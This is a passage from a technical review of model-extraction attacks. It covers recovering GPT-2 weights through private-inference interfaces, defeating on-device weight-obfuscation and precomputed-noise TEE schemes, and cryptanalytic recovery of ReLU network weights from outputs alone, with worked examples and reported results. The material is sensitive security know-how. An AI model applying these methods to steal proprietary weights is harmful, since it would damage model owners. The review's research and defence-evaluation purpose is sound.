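The original GPT-2 gives the correct token an average probability of about 4.7 percent, and the recovered one gives it about 2.1 percent. So the two models are not functionally equivalent, even though each recovered weight is close to the original. The small errors probably add up as the activations pass through the layers.

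Fine-tuning for at most six minutes removed nearly all of the gap. Six minutes of training from random weights would almost certainly not bring a language model close to these scores, so the recovered weights must contain most of what the originals had learned. The repaired copies may still differ from the originals, though. Li and colleagues don't say what text they used for fine-tuning. If it resembled Wikitext, the same training would probably have improved the originals too, putting them ahead of the copies again. Two models can also have the same perplexity but disagree about many individual tokens. Measuring how often the copy and the original predict the same token would have been a more direct test.

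Li and colleagues say that accuracy tends to fall as models get larger. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but one is plausible because a wider layer has more unknown weights per neuron, and the client must find them from the same tiny rounding errors. The shuffle causes this limit by forcing the client to use nearly equal activations. If the server returned activations in their true order, the client could use varied prompts, and the system would be much better conditioned. The decline with size is therefore weak evidence about interfaces that don't shuffle.

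### Hiding more of the computation

Some of these protocols also keep the multiplications between activations inside attention private. This hides the query and key vectors, so the client can solve only for the product of the query and key matrices. That product has 589,824 ($768^2$) unknowns per head in GPT-2, and Li and colleagues left recovering it to future work. They did recover the product of the value and output matrices, with errors below 0.004 for Pythia-70m and below 0.14 for GPT-2. They report no working copy of either model under this stricter protocol.

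They suggest two defences but test neither. The server could add noise to make matching harder, although too much noise would spoil the model's answers. Or the protocol could compute LayerNorm privately and leave only the softmax and GELU to the client, who would then be missing either the input or the output of each linear layer. Computing LayerNorm in encrypted form takes relatively little computation because it needs only one reciprocal square root per vector.

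Li and colleagues say this would make recovery impossible, which is stronger than their argument supports. The client would still see the output of one GELU and the attention scores of the next block. The two linear layers, addition and normalisation between them give equations that are no longer linear. These are much harder to solve, but they still depend on the weights.

### Scrambled weights on the user's own device

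A related problem arises when a company runs its model on a customer's device. Many processors have a *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, an isolated area that even the device's owner can't inspect. Because TEEs are slow and often have little memory, many systems run the large matrix multiplications on the device's graphics processor (GPU), which the customer can inspect. The GPU works with scrambled weights. The TEE keeps the secret key, corrects the GPU's results and computes the non-linear functions.

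The user therefore has a scrambled copy of these matrices from the start, without making any queries. Recovering the weights means undoing the scrambling.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that seven published schemes are special cases of one formula. Written with one neuron per row, it is

$$\tilde W = \Pi D\,(W+S+L).$$

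$\Pi$ reorders the rows, and $D$ multiplies each row by its own number. $S$ is a sparse mask, which changes only a small fraction of the entries. $L$ is a low-rank mask, whose rows are all combinations of the same $r$ vectors. After the GPU returns $\tilde Wx$, the TEE restores the order, divides out the scales and subtracts $Sx$ and $Lx$. This takes far less work than computing $Wx$ if $S$ has few non-zero entries and $r$ is small.

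A mask $R$ with large, independent random entries would hide the weights well. But the TEE would have to compute $Rx$, which takes as much work as $Wx$, so it would gain nothing by using the GPU. An efficient mask must have a simpler structure, and that structure leaves part of $W$ exposed. Reordering and scaling don't change the direction of any row, a sparse mask leaves most entries unchanged, and a low-rank mask doesn't affect the part of each row perpendicular to the mask's $r$ vectors.

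This information is useful because companies often make a private model by fine-tuning a public one, which usually changes the directions of the rows only slightly. Suppose the private rows are $(2,-1)$ and $(0,3)$, and the GPU holds them as $(0,6)$ and $(20,-10)$. If the public model has the rows $(2.02,-0.98)$ and $(0.03,2.99)$, the user can tell that $(20,-10)$ belongs to the first neuron and has been multiplied by about 10. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wang and colleagues used this idea in 2025 to attack five schemes based mainly on scaling and reordering.

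### A mask that every row shares

Wang and colleagues also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions. It adds a different multiple of one secret vector $v$ to each row before reordering:

$$\tilde w_i = p_iw_i+q_iv.$$

The TEE can undo this with little computation because it needs only one extra product, $v\cdot x$, for the whole matrix. But the masks are all multiples of the same vector, so together they form a matrix of rank one.

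For example, suppose the private rows are $(2,-1,1)$ and $(0,3,2)$, and $v$ is $(0,0,1)$. Multiplying the rows by 3 and 2, then adding $500v$ to the first and $-300v$ to the second, gives the scrambled rows $(6,-3,503)$ and $(0,6,-296)$. These point in almost opposite directions, and neither resembles its original. But ignoring the third entry leaves $(6,-3)$ and $(0,6)$, which have the same directions as $(2,-1)$ and $(0,3)$, so the user can again match them to a public model.

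In ArrowCloak, $v$ doesn't usually lie along one axis, but the user can find it from the matrix's singular components. The masks have to be large to hide the original directions, and they all reinforce $v$, so it dominates the matrix. In the layers of three models that Liu and colleagues measured, the estimate of $v$ was always within 0.032 degrees of the true direction.

The attack correctly matched 99.92 to 100 percent of the rows across six combinations of model and task, without querying the private models. Its copies of three classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94.4 to 99.5 percent of test inputs. The attack on BERT-base took about 12 seconds.

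The attack depends on having the right public model. When Liu and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned GPT-2 using a separately trained checkpoint of the same design, they matched only 0.09 percent of the rows, and the copy's accuracy on a two-way classification task was 52 percent, about the same as guessing. The attack needs the public model's information because the scrambled matrix has only as many entries as the private one, too few to determine both the private weights and the mask. A company that trained its model from scratch and kept every version private would not be exposed to this attack.

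ArrowCloak's designers had argued that undoing it was as hard as learning with errors, the problem that BAYHENN's designers also relied on. Liu and colleagues found several gaps in this argument, mainly that the designers rewrote their problem to resemble learning with errors, when they needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors. The designers had also checked that the changes made by fine-tuning looked like suitable random errors. BERT-base passed these checks in every protected layer, but Liu and colleagues still matched all its rows.

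Using more secret vectors makes the copy worse, but it also gives the TEE more correction work. The user can't separate the private weights from the mask in the $r$ masked directions, and in effect has to take that part of each row from the public model. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT-base, whose token vectors have 768 entries. The last column gives the TEE's correction work as a share of the work of doing all the protected multiplications itself.

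| Secret vectors, $r$ | Rows matched | Copy agrees with original | TEE's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

By the time the copy is no better than random guessing, the TEE performs as many arithmetic operations as it would without the GPU. These figures don't measure running time.

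### Fixed and fresh masks

Masking the activations has a similar limit. The random mask that Refael and colleagues add to each activation is safe if the server draws a new one every time. When the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, adding a uniformly random value makes every result equally likely, whatever the original value was.

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, examine a shortcut. For a fresh mask $m$, somebody has to compute $Wm$, which takes as much work as the multiplication the TEE wanted to avoid. The TEE could instead store a few masks $n_1,\dots,n_K$ with their effects $Wn_1,\dots,Wn_K$, and combine them with new random coefficients each time:

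$$m=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_in_i,\qquad Wm=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i\,Wn_i.$$

The masks are likely to differ from one another, but they all lie in the same $K$-dimensional space. In LLaMA-3 8B, an openly published language model, the masked activation has 14,336 entries. With $K=10$, the user gets 14,336 numbers from each message, while the mask adds only ten unknown coefficients. If the masks were not confined to a shared space, each would add 14,336 unknowns, and the user would always have more unknowns than numbers to solve for them.

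Saini and colleagues tested this on a simulated system modelled on TransLinkGuard, a published scheme that hides weights by reordering them. They argue that TransLinkGuard would need stored masks to run at a usable speed. Their attacker can send the TEE false activations, so this is a case of write access. The attack failed completely until the attacker had seen $K$ masks, then always succeeded. Once the attacker knew the space of the masks, they could remove the masks from later messages and find the secret order of the weights. This took 14,346 queries per layer (one for each entry and ten for the masks) and about six minutes. The arithmetic uses whole numbers, so the recovery had no rounding errors, unlike the one by Li and colleagues. The copy was exactly as accurate as the original on a set of mathematics problems.

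Storing more masks only made the attack take proportionally longer. Combining a random subset of them each time increased the number of samples needed but didn't prevent the attack. Fresh masks would prevent it, but on real TEE hardware they made LLaMA-3 8B 37 to 55 times slower. With a 128-token prompt, the first output token took 187 seconds instead of 3.6.

The TEE could also store precomputed masks and use each one only once. That would be secure, because the weakness comes from reusing masks. But each token needs a new mask in every layer. By Saini and colleagues' estimate of memory use, a TEE with 128 MB could hold at most about 56 masks per layer, enough for 56 tokens.

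Renewing a mask doesn't help much if the new one has the same simple structure. Some of the schemes that Zhou and colleagues study scramble the weights again from time to time, so the user collects several versions of the same matrix. If the user takes the rows for the same $k$ neurons from two versions, those $2k$ rows normally span only $k+2r$ dimensions, since each version's mask adds $r$. Rows from different neurons span more. With $k=32$ and $r=2$, they can span up to 64 dimensions, compared with 36 for the same neurons. The user can therefore match the versions even without a public model. Under mild conditions, four versions are enough to remove the low-rank masks. Zhou and colleagues use a public model and a small amount of labelled data to deal with the remaining scales and sparse mask.

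They report accurate copies of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They also propose a stronger scheme that mixes rows and columns with one another instead of only reordering them. On average, it reduced the copies' accuracy to about what an attacker could achieve without seeing any weights. But they tested it only against their existing attack, not one designed for the new scheme, and they don't claim it is secure in general.

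Even masking the activations with new masks each time doesn't protect weights that are only reordered on the GPU. The user can still compare the rows of those weights with those of a public model, as Wang and colleagues did. Some newer GPUs can run the whole model in protected memory, so the user never sees the weights or the activations. Liu and colleagues note that mature support for this is mostly limited to recent Nvidia server hardware, which leaves out most of the devices these schemes are meant for.

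## How can a ReLU network's weights be recovered from its outputs alone?

Even when an interface hides every activation, a caller can recover the weights of some small ReLU networks from their inputs and final outputs, because every neuron puts a kink in the output where it switches on or off. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) turned this observation into the method that much of the later work builds on, in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*.

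Carlini and colleagues treat the network as a cipher whose secret key is the weights. A codebreaker who can encrypt chosen messages may learn about the key by comparing the results for pairs of messages that differ slightly, and the caller does the same with the network's inputs. Cipher designers take great care to make such comparisons useless, but neural network designers care about accuracy, so the researchers thought it would be surprising if the networks resisted this attack.

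The method works only if the caller knows the number and width of the network's layers, can submit any numbers as input, and receives the raw output in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits. Every activation function must also be a ReLU. Carlini and colleagues consider only the ReLU requirement fundamental, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) describes an attack that recovers the architecture too. GELU and SiLU have no kinks, so the method doesn't work on the many language models that use them.

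### Finding the points where a neuron switches

Each ReLU either passes on its input or returns zero. As long as no neuron switches between the two, the whole network acts as one linear layer, so its output has a constant slope in any given direction. The slope changes abruptly where a neuron switches. An input at which a neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero is a *critical point* of that neuron, and together these points form the neuron's boundary.

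The caller looks for critical points along a line. On the inputs $(t,0)$, the small network from the first section computes

$$f(t,0)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2t+3)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-2)+1.$$

Its slope is 0 up to $t=-1.5$, then 4 up to $t=2$, and 1 after that. The caller doesn't know this formula but can measure the slope anywhere with two queries close together. Different slopes at $t=-3$ and $t=0$ mean that a neuron switches between them. Repeatedly halving the interval would locate the switch, but this takes at least one query per binary digit of precision.

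Jagielski and colleagues found a shortcut. If only one neuron switches in the interval, the graph is two straight pieces, and the caller can calculate where they meet. At $t=-3$ the output is 1 and the slope 0, and at $t=0$ the output is 7 and the slope 4. The lines $y=1$ and $y=7+4t$ meet at $t=-1.5$, and a query there confirms that the output is 1. If the caller had started with the interval from −3 to 4, the two lines would have met at $t=-12$, outside the interval, which shows that more than one neuron switches. The caller then needs to split the interval, as they also do when the lines meet inside it but the real output at that point is different. The shortcut locates a critical point to more than 20 binary digits with a small, fixed number of queries.

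In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron's pre-activation changes at a constant rate along a straight line through input space, so a long enough line crosses every neuron's boundary exactly once, unless it is parallel to one.

### From a change in slope to a signature

A network with a single hidden neuron shows the next step most clearly:

$$f(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1-6x_2+3).$$

The point $(1,1)$ is critical because $3-6+3=0$. The caller finds this point, then queries points on both sides of it in three directions, changing each affected entry by 0.1.

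| Direction | Output one step back | Output at (1, 1) | Output one step forward | Slopes before and after | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 and 6 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | −12 and 0 | 12 |
| (1, 1) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −6 and 0 | 6 |

The first two rows show that the second weight is twice as large as the first, but not whether the two have the same sign. In a direction $v$, the change in slope is

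$$a\,|w\cdot v|,$$

where $w$ is the neuron's weight vector and $a$ its outgoing weight, and the absolute value hides the sign. The third row supplies the missing information. Weights of the same sign would have added up to a change of 18, whereas weights of opposite sign partly cancel and leave 6. The weights are therefore in the ratio 1 to −2. The vector $(1,-2)$ is the neuron's *signature*, which gives the weights up to a scale factor and an overall sign.

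The critical point also gives the bias that goes with this signature. The pre-activation is zero at $(1,1)$, so $1-2+b=0$ and $b=1$.

The calculation also works in a network with many neurons. The other neurons contribute the same slope on both sides of the critical point, so their contributions cancel when the caller subtracts, as long as the steps are too small to make any of them switch. With more inputs, the caller tests every axis, and then the sum of the first axis and each of the others. When Abad and colleagues used this procedure on networks with 784 inputs, it took 6,268 queries per critical point, four for each of the 784 axes and 783 sums.

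The idea of comparing slopes came from *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018), which studied services that explain a prediction by returning the *gradient*, the list of the output's slopes along all the input axes. In the example, the gradient is $(6,-12)$ on one side of the boundary and $(0,0)$ on the other, so two gradient queries replace the seven output queries used for the table. Milli and colleagues proved that recovering a network with one layer of $h$ hidden neurons takes on the order of $h\log h$ gradient queries, however many inputs it has. Using outputs alone would take about $d$ times as many queries, where $d$ is the number of inputs, because each gradient contains $d$ numbers. Jagielski and colleagues then removed the need for gradient queries by estimating the slopes from outputs.

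### Scale and sign

The signature leaves two things unknown. The first is the neuron's scale. The original pre-activation is $3(x_1-2x_2+1)$, and the caller can't find the factor 3. This is harmless because a copy that uses $x_1-2x_2+1$ with an outgoing weight of 6 instead of 2 is a positive rescaling of the original and gives the same outputs.

The sign does matter, because a neuron with pre-activation $-x_1+2x_2-1$ has the same boundary and produces the same changes in slope but is active on the opposite side. At $(2,1)$, the original network returns 6, while a copy with the wrong sign would return 0.

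With only one neuron, the caller can settle the sign by checking on which side the output is zero. Other neurons usually make both sides non-zero. Suppose the slope along some line rises from 4 to 10 at $t=0$. Two different formulas fit:

$$4t+6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=10t+6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-t).$$

In the left formula, the neuron turns on as $t$ increases, and the other neurons contribute a slope of 4. In the right formula, the neuron turns off, and the others contribute a slope of 10. The two formulas agree for every $t$, so we can't tell from measurements around this one neuron whether it turns on or off as $t$ increases.

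If the layer has no more neurons than inputs, the caller can usually change one pre-activation while keeping the others at zero. In the small network, both hidden pre-activations are zero at $(-1,1)$, where the output is 1. The caller can work out this point from the signatures and biases, and can also find that moving in the direction $(3,-1)$ changes the first pre-activation but not the second. Moving forward along this direction leads to $(2,0)$, where the output is 15, and moving backward leads to $(-4,2)$, where it is still 1. The output changes only if the first neuron turns on, so that neuron must be on at $(2,0)$.

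After finding the second neuron's sign in the same way, the caller knows the first layer and can calculate the hidden activations for any input. Each earlier query now gives an input-output pair for the last layer, and least squares finds that layer's weights and bias, just as with read access. This step leaves no sign ambiguity because no ReLU follows the last layer.

Jagielski and colleagues tested the whole procedure on handwritten-digit classifiers with one hidden layer and 12,500 to 100,000 parameters. It took between 150,000 and 1.2 million queries, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on at least 99.98 percent of the test images. But roughly one slope estimate in 10,000 was wrong. Each mistake makes a weight wrong, which in turn makes the neuron's bias wrong and affects its pre-activation on every input.

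### Peeling off one layer after another

Carlini and colleagues extended the method to deeper networks. Once the caller knows the first layer, they can compute its output and treat the remaining layers as a smaller network, then recover the second layer the same way, and so on. This is very difficult because the caller cannot directly set the deeper layers' inputs or observe their outputs.

A line through the input space crosses the boundaries of neurons in every layer, and the output doesn't show which layer a critical point belongs to. The caller therefore runs the first-layer calculation on every critical point and looks for signatures that recur, because a first-layer neuron has a straight boundary and gives the same signature everywhere on it. A deeper neuron's boundary bends wherever a neuron in an earlier layer switches on or off, so its signature changes along the boundary.

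For example, suppose the two hidden neurons of the small network feed another layer, in which one neuron has the weights $(1,-1)$. Where both hidden neurons are on, a unit step along the first input axis changes them by $(2,1)$, and a step along the second by $(-1,3)$. The deeper neuron's pre-activation therefore changes by 1 and −4, so its apparent signature is $(1,-4)$. Where the second hidden neuron is off, the apparent signature is $(2,-1)$. (This equals the first hidden neuron's signature only because so few neurons are involved, and such coincidences are rare in wider layers.) The caller keeps the signatures that appear at several points and sets the others aside for later layers. If all $N$ neurons in a network are equally easy to find, the caller needs well over $N\log N$ critical points to see each neuron at least twice.

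*A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga, 2020) proposes a defence that would make this sorting harder. The defence adds small networks between the layers, and each one returns nearly the same values it receives. The final output barely changes, but the extra ReLUs add boundaries that the caller must tell apart from the real ones. The added networks also have to introduce a little noise, because otherwise their boundaries may lie so far from the existing ones, or so close and parallel to them, that the caller would miss them. With read access, the caller wouldn't need to sort anything, because the interface shows which layer each activation comes from and, unless the server shuffles the activations, its position.

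The next difficulty is that the caller can't set a deeper layer's input. A caller with write access could raise one hidden activation and leave the rest alone, but changing the network's input usually moves many hidden activations at once. The caller therefore moves the input in several random directions, uses the recovered layers to calculate how the hidden activations move, and solves for the weights. In the example, the movements $(2,1)$ and $(-1,3)$ go with slope changes in the ratio 1 to −4, so

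$$2w_1+w_2=1,\qquad -w_1+3w_2=-4,$$

which gives $w_1=1$ and $w_2=-1$, again up to scale and sign. These equations can run short. If a network has 10 inputs and 15 active neurons in its first hidden layer, the hidden vector can move in at most 10 independent directions near any one point, which is too few to determine 15 weights. Abad and colleagues explain how to combine the equations from several points on the same neuron's boundary.

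### Weights behind inactive neurons

On average, about half of the neurons in the previous layer are off at any given critical point. Their activations stay at zero when the input moves slightly, so the slopes contain no information about the weights that multiply them. The caller gets only a partial signature and has to fill in the rest from other critical points of the same neuron, where different neurons in the previous layer are on. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes these observations as exposing complementary subsets of the weights.

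Suppose that two critical points give

$$(1,\,-2,\,?,\,3,\,?)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(2,\,-4,\,5,\,?,\,1).$$

The caller doesn't know in advance that the two vectors belong to the same neuron, but the first two entries have the same ratio in both, which would be unlikely if the vectors came from different neurons. Doubling the first vector makes the shared entries equal, and combining the two gives $(2,-4,5,6,1)$. This test needs at least two shared entries. With real measurements, Carlini and colleagues count two entries as equal if they differ by less than 0.00001, and require more matches as the number of inputs grows.

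Zero activations also limit what a caller with read access can learn, but that caller can combine all the queries into one linear system without working out which observations belong together. A caller with write access can replace the zeros.

### Signs in wide layers

The sign test described above works in a deeper network only if the caller can find an input that produces the required hidden activations. This is impossible in general when a layer has more neurons than the network has inputs. Even when the layers narrow, such an input may not exist, because every hidden activation along the way must be zero or positive.

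For the remaining networks, Carlini and colleagues try every combination of signs. To test a combination, they use a neuron in the next layer, whose pre-activation $w\cdot h+b$ is zero at all its critical points. They collect many such points by following the neuron's boundary from one bend to the next, until each neuron with an unknown sign has been on at some of the points and off at others. For each combination of signs, they calculate the hidden vectors $h$ at these points and check whether a single $w$ and $b$ satisfy $w\cdot h+b=0$ at every point, which is almost certainly impossible unless the signs are right.

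The number of queries grows only in proportion to the size of the network, because the same points can be used to test every combination of signs. But the amount of calculation doubles with each extra neuron. A layer of 20 neurons has about a million combinations, which a computer can check, but a layer of 100 has about $10^{30}$. Canales-Martínez and colleagues later found a method whose running time grows only polynomially. A caller who can read pre-activations sees their signs directly and doesn't need to search.

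### Errors that grow with depth

Each slope is the difference between two nearly equal outputs divided by a small step, which magnifies rounding errors. A larger step would reduce these errors but might make another neuron switch. Carlini and colleagues initially recovered the first layer's weights with errors of about $10^{-6}$. These errors affected the hidden activations they calculated for the second layer, and the errors in that layer's weights rose to about $10^{-4}$. Errors of that size can be enough to make the third layer unrecoverable. With read access, the caller would use each layer's actual input instead of one calculated from an imperfect copy, so errors wouldn't build up this way.

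The attack refines its estimate of each layer's weights before moving on to the next layer. It uses the approximate copy to calculate inputs at which a given neuron's pre-activation should be exactly zero. The real critical points lie nearby, and a search along a short segment finds them. At each corrected point, the hidden vector $h$ satisfies $w\cdot h+b=0$, so enough points give a new linear system for the neuron's weights. Some searches end on another neuron's boundary, so the method for solving the system has to tolerate some false equations. This step reduced the relative error in a layer's weights from about $2^{-15}$ (three parts in 100,000) to $2^{-35}$ (three parts in 100 billion) or better.

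### What the 2020 attack recovered

The table gives results for six networks, each with one output. The widths run from the input to the last hidden layer. The worst-case error is an upper limit on the difference between the copy's output and the original's for any input within a large region.

| Widths | Weights | Queries | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784, 32 | 25,120 | $2^{19.2}$ (600,000) | $2^{-27.4}$ |
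| 784, 128 | 100,480 | $2^{21.5}$ (3.0 million) | $2^{-24.7}$ |
| 10, 10, 10 | 210 | $2^{16.0}$ (66,000) | $2^{-38.0}$ |
| 10, 20, 20 | 620 | $2^{17.1}$ (140,000) | $2^{-38.7}$ |
| 40, 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | $2^{17.8}$ (230,000) | $2^{-23.4}$ |
| 80, 40, 20 | 4,020 | $2^{18.5}$ (370,000) | $2^{-40.4}$ |

(For the fourth network, the paper prints 420 parameters, but layers of these widths have 620 weights.)

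The largest network attacked was a handwritten-digit classifier with about 100,000 parameters. The attack took less than an hour, and the copy's output differs from the original's by at most about $2^{-25}$, or three parts in 100 million. For the network with about 4,000 parameters, the maximum error is below one part in a trillion. The copies are therefore functionally equivalent to the originals for practical purposes, which agreement on test images could not have established.

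The earlier method of Jagielski and colleagues used fewer queries on the first two networks, about 300,000 and 1.2 million. But its copies had worst-case errors of about 23 and 34, even though copies of this kind had labelled the test images almost perfectly. For deeper networks, the comparison method is one Rolnick and Körding developed at about the same time. It used about four million queries on the third network, with a worst-case error of about 0.1, and failed in all ten attempts on the fourth.

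To calculate the worst-case error, Carlini and colleagues first had to match the copy's neurons with the original's and give them the same scale. This failed for some networks, even though the copy's outputs were correct to within $2^{-45}$ on practically all inputs. They suspected that these networks had symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling neurons, which is consistent with the extra symmetries mathematicians have since described.

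The results provide less evidence about large, deep networks. The two largest networks in the table have only one hidden layer, so the attack never had to recover a layer using an imperfect copy of earlier ones. Of the deeper networks, only the fourth has a layer wider than its input, and its hidden layers have 20 neurons each, few enough to try every combination of signs.

High-precision outputs were also essential. Abad and colleagues tested the signature calculation on digit classifiers with one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons, scaling each neuron's weight vector to length 1. The largest error in a neuron's weights and bias was typically about $10^{-10}$ with 64-bit arithmetic, 0.004 with 32-bit arithmetic, and 0.2 with 16-bit arithmetic, which is too large to be useful. Only about 1 percent of the 16-bit attempts found a usable critical point. When a network has several outputs, the same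 neuron's switching can be detected in all of them. Combining the outputs reduced the 32-bit error to 0.0008 with a quarter of the queries, but made no real difference for these networks at 16 bits.

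## How far has recovery from outputs alone got?

In the attack that Carlini and colleagues published in 2020, the search for the neurons' signs took twice as long for each extra neuron in a layer, and the attack had recovered no network with more than three hidden layers. Researchers have since found faster ways to determine the signs and have recovered most of the weights of networks with eight hidden layers, though each of those layers had only eight neurons. Other attacks need less than the raw output, in some cases only a single label per query.

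### Finding signs without trying every combination

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced the search for signs with three methods whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons.

The simplest method solves one linear system for a whole layer. Suppose the caller has both signatures of the small network from the first section, but has the second neuron's sign wrong. The caller's version has the weights $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,-3)$ with biases 3 and 2, so at the input $(1,0)$ it gives pre-activations of 5 and 1. A small step $s$ along the first axis changes these by $2s$ and $-s$, and the real network's output changes by $4s$. A step along the second axis changes them by $-s$ and $-3s$, and the output by $-2s$. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the factors by which changes in the two pre-activations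 reach the output. Then

$$2c_1-c_2=4,\qquad -c_1-3c_2=-2,$$

which gives $c_1=2$ and $c_2=0$. The second neuron has no effect on the output here, so it must be off. But the caller's version of it has a pre-activation of 1, which would turn it on, so its sign is wrong.

For a layer of $n$ neurons, this takes only $n+1$ queries, but it requires an input around which the caller can move the $n$ pre-activations in $n$ independent directions. Such an input usually exists for the first two layers if the network doesn't widen, but rarely for deeper ones, because neurons that are off block some of the movement. Canales-Martínez and colleagues counted the independent directions in a network with 3,072 inputs and eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. On average, 127 remained after the first layer, 80 after the second, and about 68 after each layer from the fourth onwards. The number levels off because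 each weight matrix mixes the remaining directions, so the next set of ReLUs doesn't remove half of them again.

For the layers in between, the researchers use a "neuron wiggle" to find each neuron's sign. The caller starts at a critical point of one neuron and moves the input in the direction that changes that neuron's pre-activation the most compared with the others. A step one way turns the neuron on, and a step the other way turns it off. Let $e$ be the change in output that passes through this neuron when it is on, and $r$ the change that passes through all the others. The output changes by $e+r$ on the active side and by $-r$ on the inactive side, so the larger change usually marks the active side. With $e=5$ and $r=1$, the changes have sizes 6 and 1, and the caller gets the sign right. With $e=5$ and $r=-3$, the sizes are 2 and 3, and the caller gets it wrong. When $e$ and $r$ have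 opposite signs, the test succeeds only if $|e| > 2|r|$.

At different critical points of the same neuron, different combinations of neurons in later layers are active, so $e$ and $r$ differ. The caller therefore repeats the test at 200 points and takes a majority vote.

Voting is less reliable in the last hidden layer because each neuron's outgoing weight is the same on every input, so if that weight is very small, the test may fail at every point. But constant outgoing weights also let the caller recover the signs another way. The changes in slope at critical points don't depend on the signs, so the caller can use them to measure the outgoing weights. The output on each further input then gives a linear equation in which only the signs and the output bias are unknown.

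The 256-neuron network was a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and had about 1.25 million parameters. Trying every combination of signs would have taken about $10^{77}$ attempts per layer. The two linear systems gave every sign in layers 1, 2 and 8. Voting got 1,277 of the 1,280 signs in layers 3 to 7 right, and the votes on the other three were close, with one split 105 to 95. The researchers put the total time at about 30 minutes on a computer with 256 cores. This assumes that the cores work on a layer's neurons in parallel, because each neuron took nearly four minutes.

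The test covered only the signs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues assumed that the caller already had every neuron's signature, which their abstract doesn't mention. So they showed that signs need not be the bottleneck, but they didn't recover this network from its outputs.

### What stopped the attack at the third layer

Signatures turned out to be the harder problem. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attacks had recovered them on at most three layers, except in one sharply narrowing network, where the fourth was also recovered. In 2024, Foerster and colleagues tried to recover the fourth layer of a digit classifier with 16 neurons per layer. They started with perfect copies of the first three layers, but after 36 hours they had recovered only 6 of the 16 neurons.

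Liu and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. One is the shortage of equations described in the previous section, which is more common in deeper layers. If three neurons are active in the previous layer but only two in an earlier layer, the caller has at most two equations for three weights. The 2020 attack then treated one of the many solutions as the signature. In the fourth layer of a network with eight neurons per layer, only about 6 percent of the critical points gave a unique solution.

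The remedy is to keep the whole set of solutions from each point and look for a signature that two points have in common. Suppose that a neuron's true weights are $(1,2,3,4)$. At one critical point, the third and fourth neurons of the previous layer always move by the same amount, so the caller learns only that

$$w_1=1,\qquad w_2=2,\qquad w_3+w_4=7.$$

At another point, the first two neurons move together, and the unknown scale happens to be twice as large:

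$$w_1+w_2=6,\qquad w_3=6,\qquad w_4=8.$$

The first two weights sum to 3 at one point and 6 at the other, and the last two sum to 7 and 14. Both ratios are 2, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the points belonged to different neurons. Halving the second set of values gives the missing weights, 3 and 4. With this step, the caller could use at least 90 percent of the target layer's critical points.

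The other cause is that the caller can mistake deeper neurons for neurons in the layer under attack. A deeper neuron's apparent signature changes only when a neuron in between switches on or off, but the 2020 attack relies on it changing often and keeps signatures that recur. In the example from the previous section, a deeper neuron had the apparent signature $(1,-4)$ wherever both hidden neurons were on. Two of its critical points in that region would both give $(1,-4)$, and the caller would take the neuron for a first-layer one.

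To filter out such cases, the caller uses the supposed signature to predict the neuron's boundary, then checks about 100 points along this predicted boundary against the real network. If the real boundary is missing from any of them, it has bent at a neuron the caller hasn't recovered yet, so the neuron being tested belongs to a deeper layer. Because some deeper neurons pass this test, Liu and colleagues also discard groups of matching signatures that are unusually small, and groups that match many points already known to be deeper or still lack many entries after such a match.

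Groups of critical points from deeper layers are mainly a problem in narrow networks, because in wide ones two critical points rarely share the same pattern of active neurons. For the fourth layer of a network with 256 neurons per layer, 189 groups contained more than two critical points, and only three of those groups came from deeper layers. But comparing the sets of solutions takes far longer at that width.

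### Eight layers from start to finish

Liu and colleagues also had to improve the sign recovery. Foerster and colleagues had found that in many networks the vote stays close however many critical points the caller tests, so they went back to trying every combination of signs for the doubtful neurons. Liu and colleagues instead combine the vote with the linear system. Suppose a layer has eight neurons but the caller can move their pre-activations in only five independent directions. If the vote clearly shows that three neurons are off at that input, the caller can set their factors to zero, which leaves five equations in five unknowns. In one digit classifier with eight neurons per layer, the combined method got every sign right in all seven layers tested, while voting alone did so in only two. The combined method also got every sign right in the CIFAR-10 network of Canales-Martínez and colleagues,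 where voting alone made 15 mistakes under a limited budget. Both comparisons assumed correct weights in the earlier layers.

They then ran the whole attack from raw outputs on two networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons:

| Network | Weights recovered | Inputs covered | Largest relative error on covered inputs | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 99.90% | 73% | 0.00036 | about 930 million | 19.5 hours |
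| Handwritten digits | 99.68% | 75% | 0.00003 | about 300 million | 1.8 hours |

The second column counts only weights that can affect the output within the region the attack searched. It overstates the quality of the copies because about 98 percent of the CIFAR-10 network's weights are in its first layer, which is the easiest to recover. From the third layer to the eighth, the attack found between 90 and 95 percent. The third column gives the share of inputs on which no missing weight affects the output. On the remaining quarter or so, the copy may be wrong by any amount, so it is functionally equivalent to the original only on part of the region.

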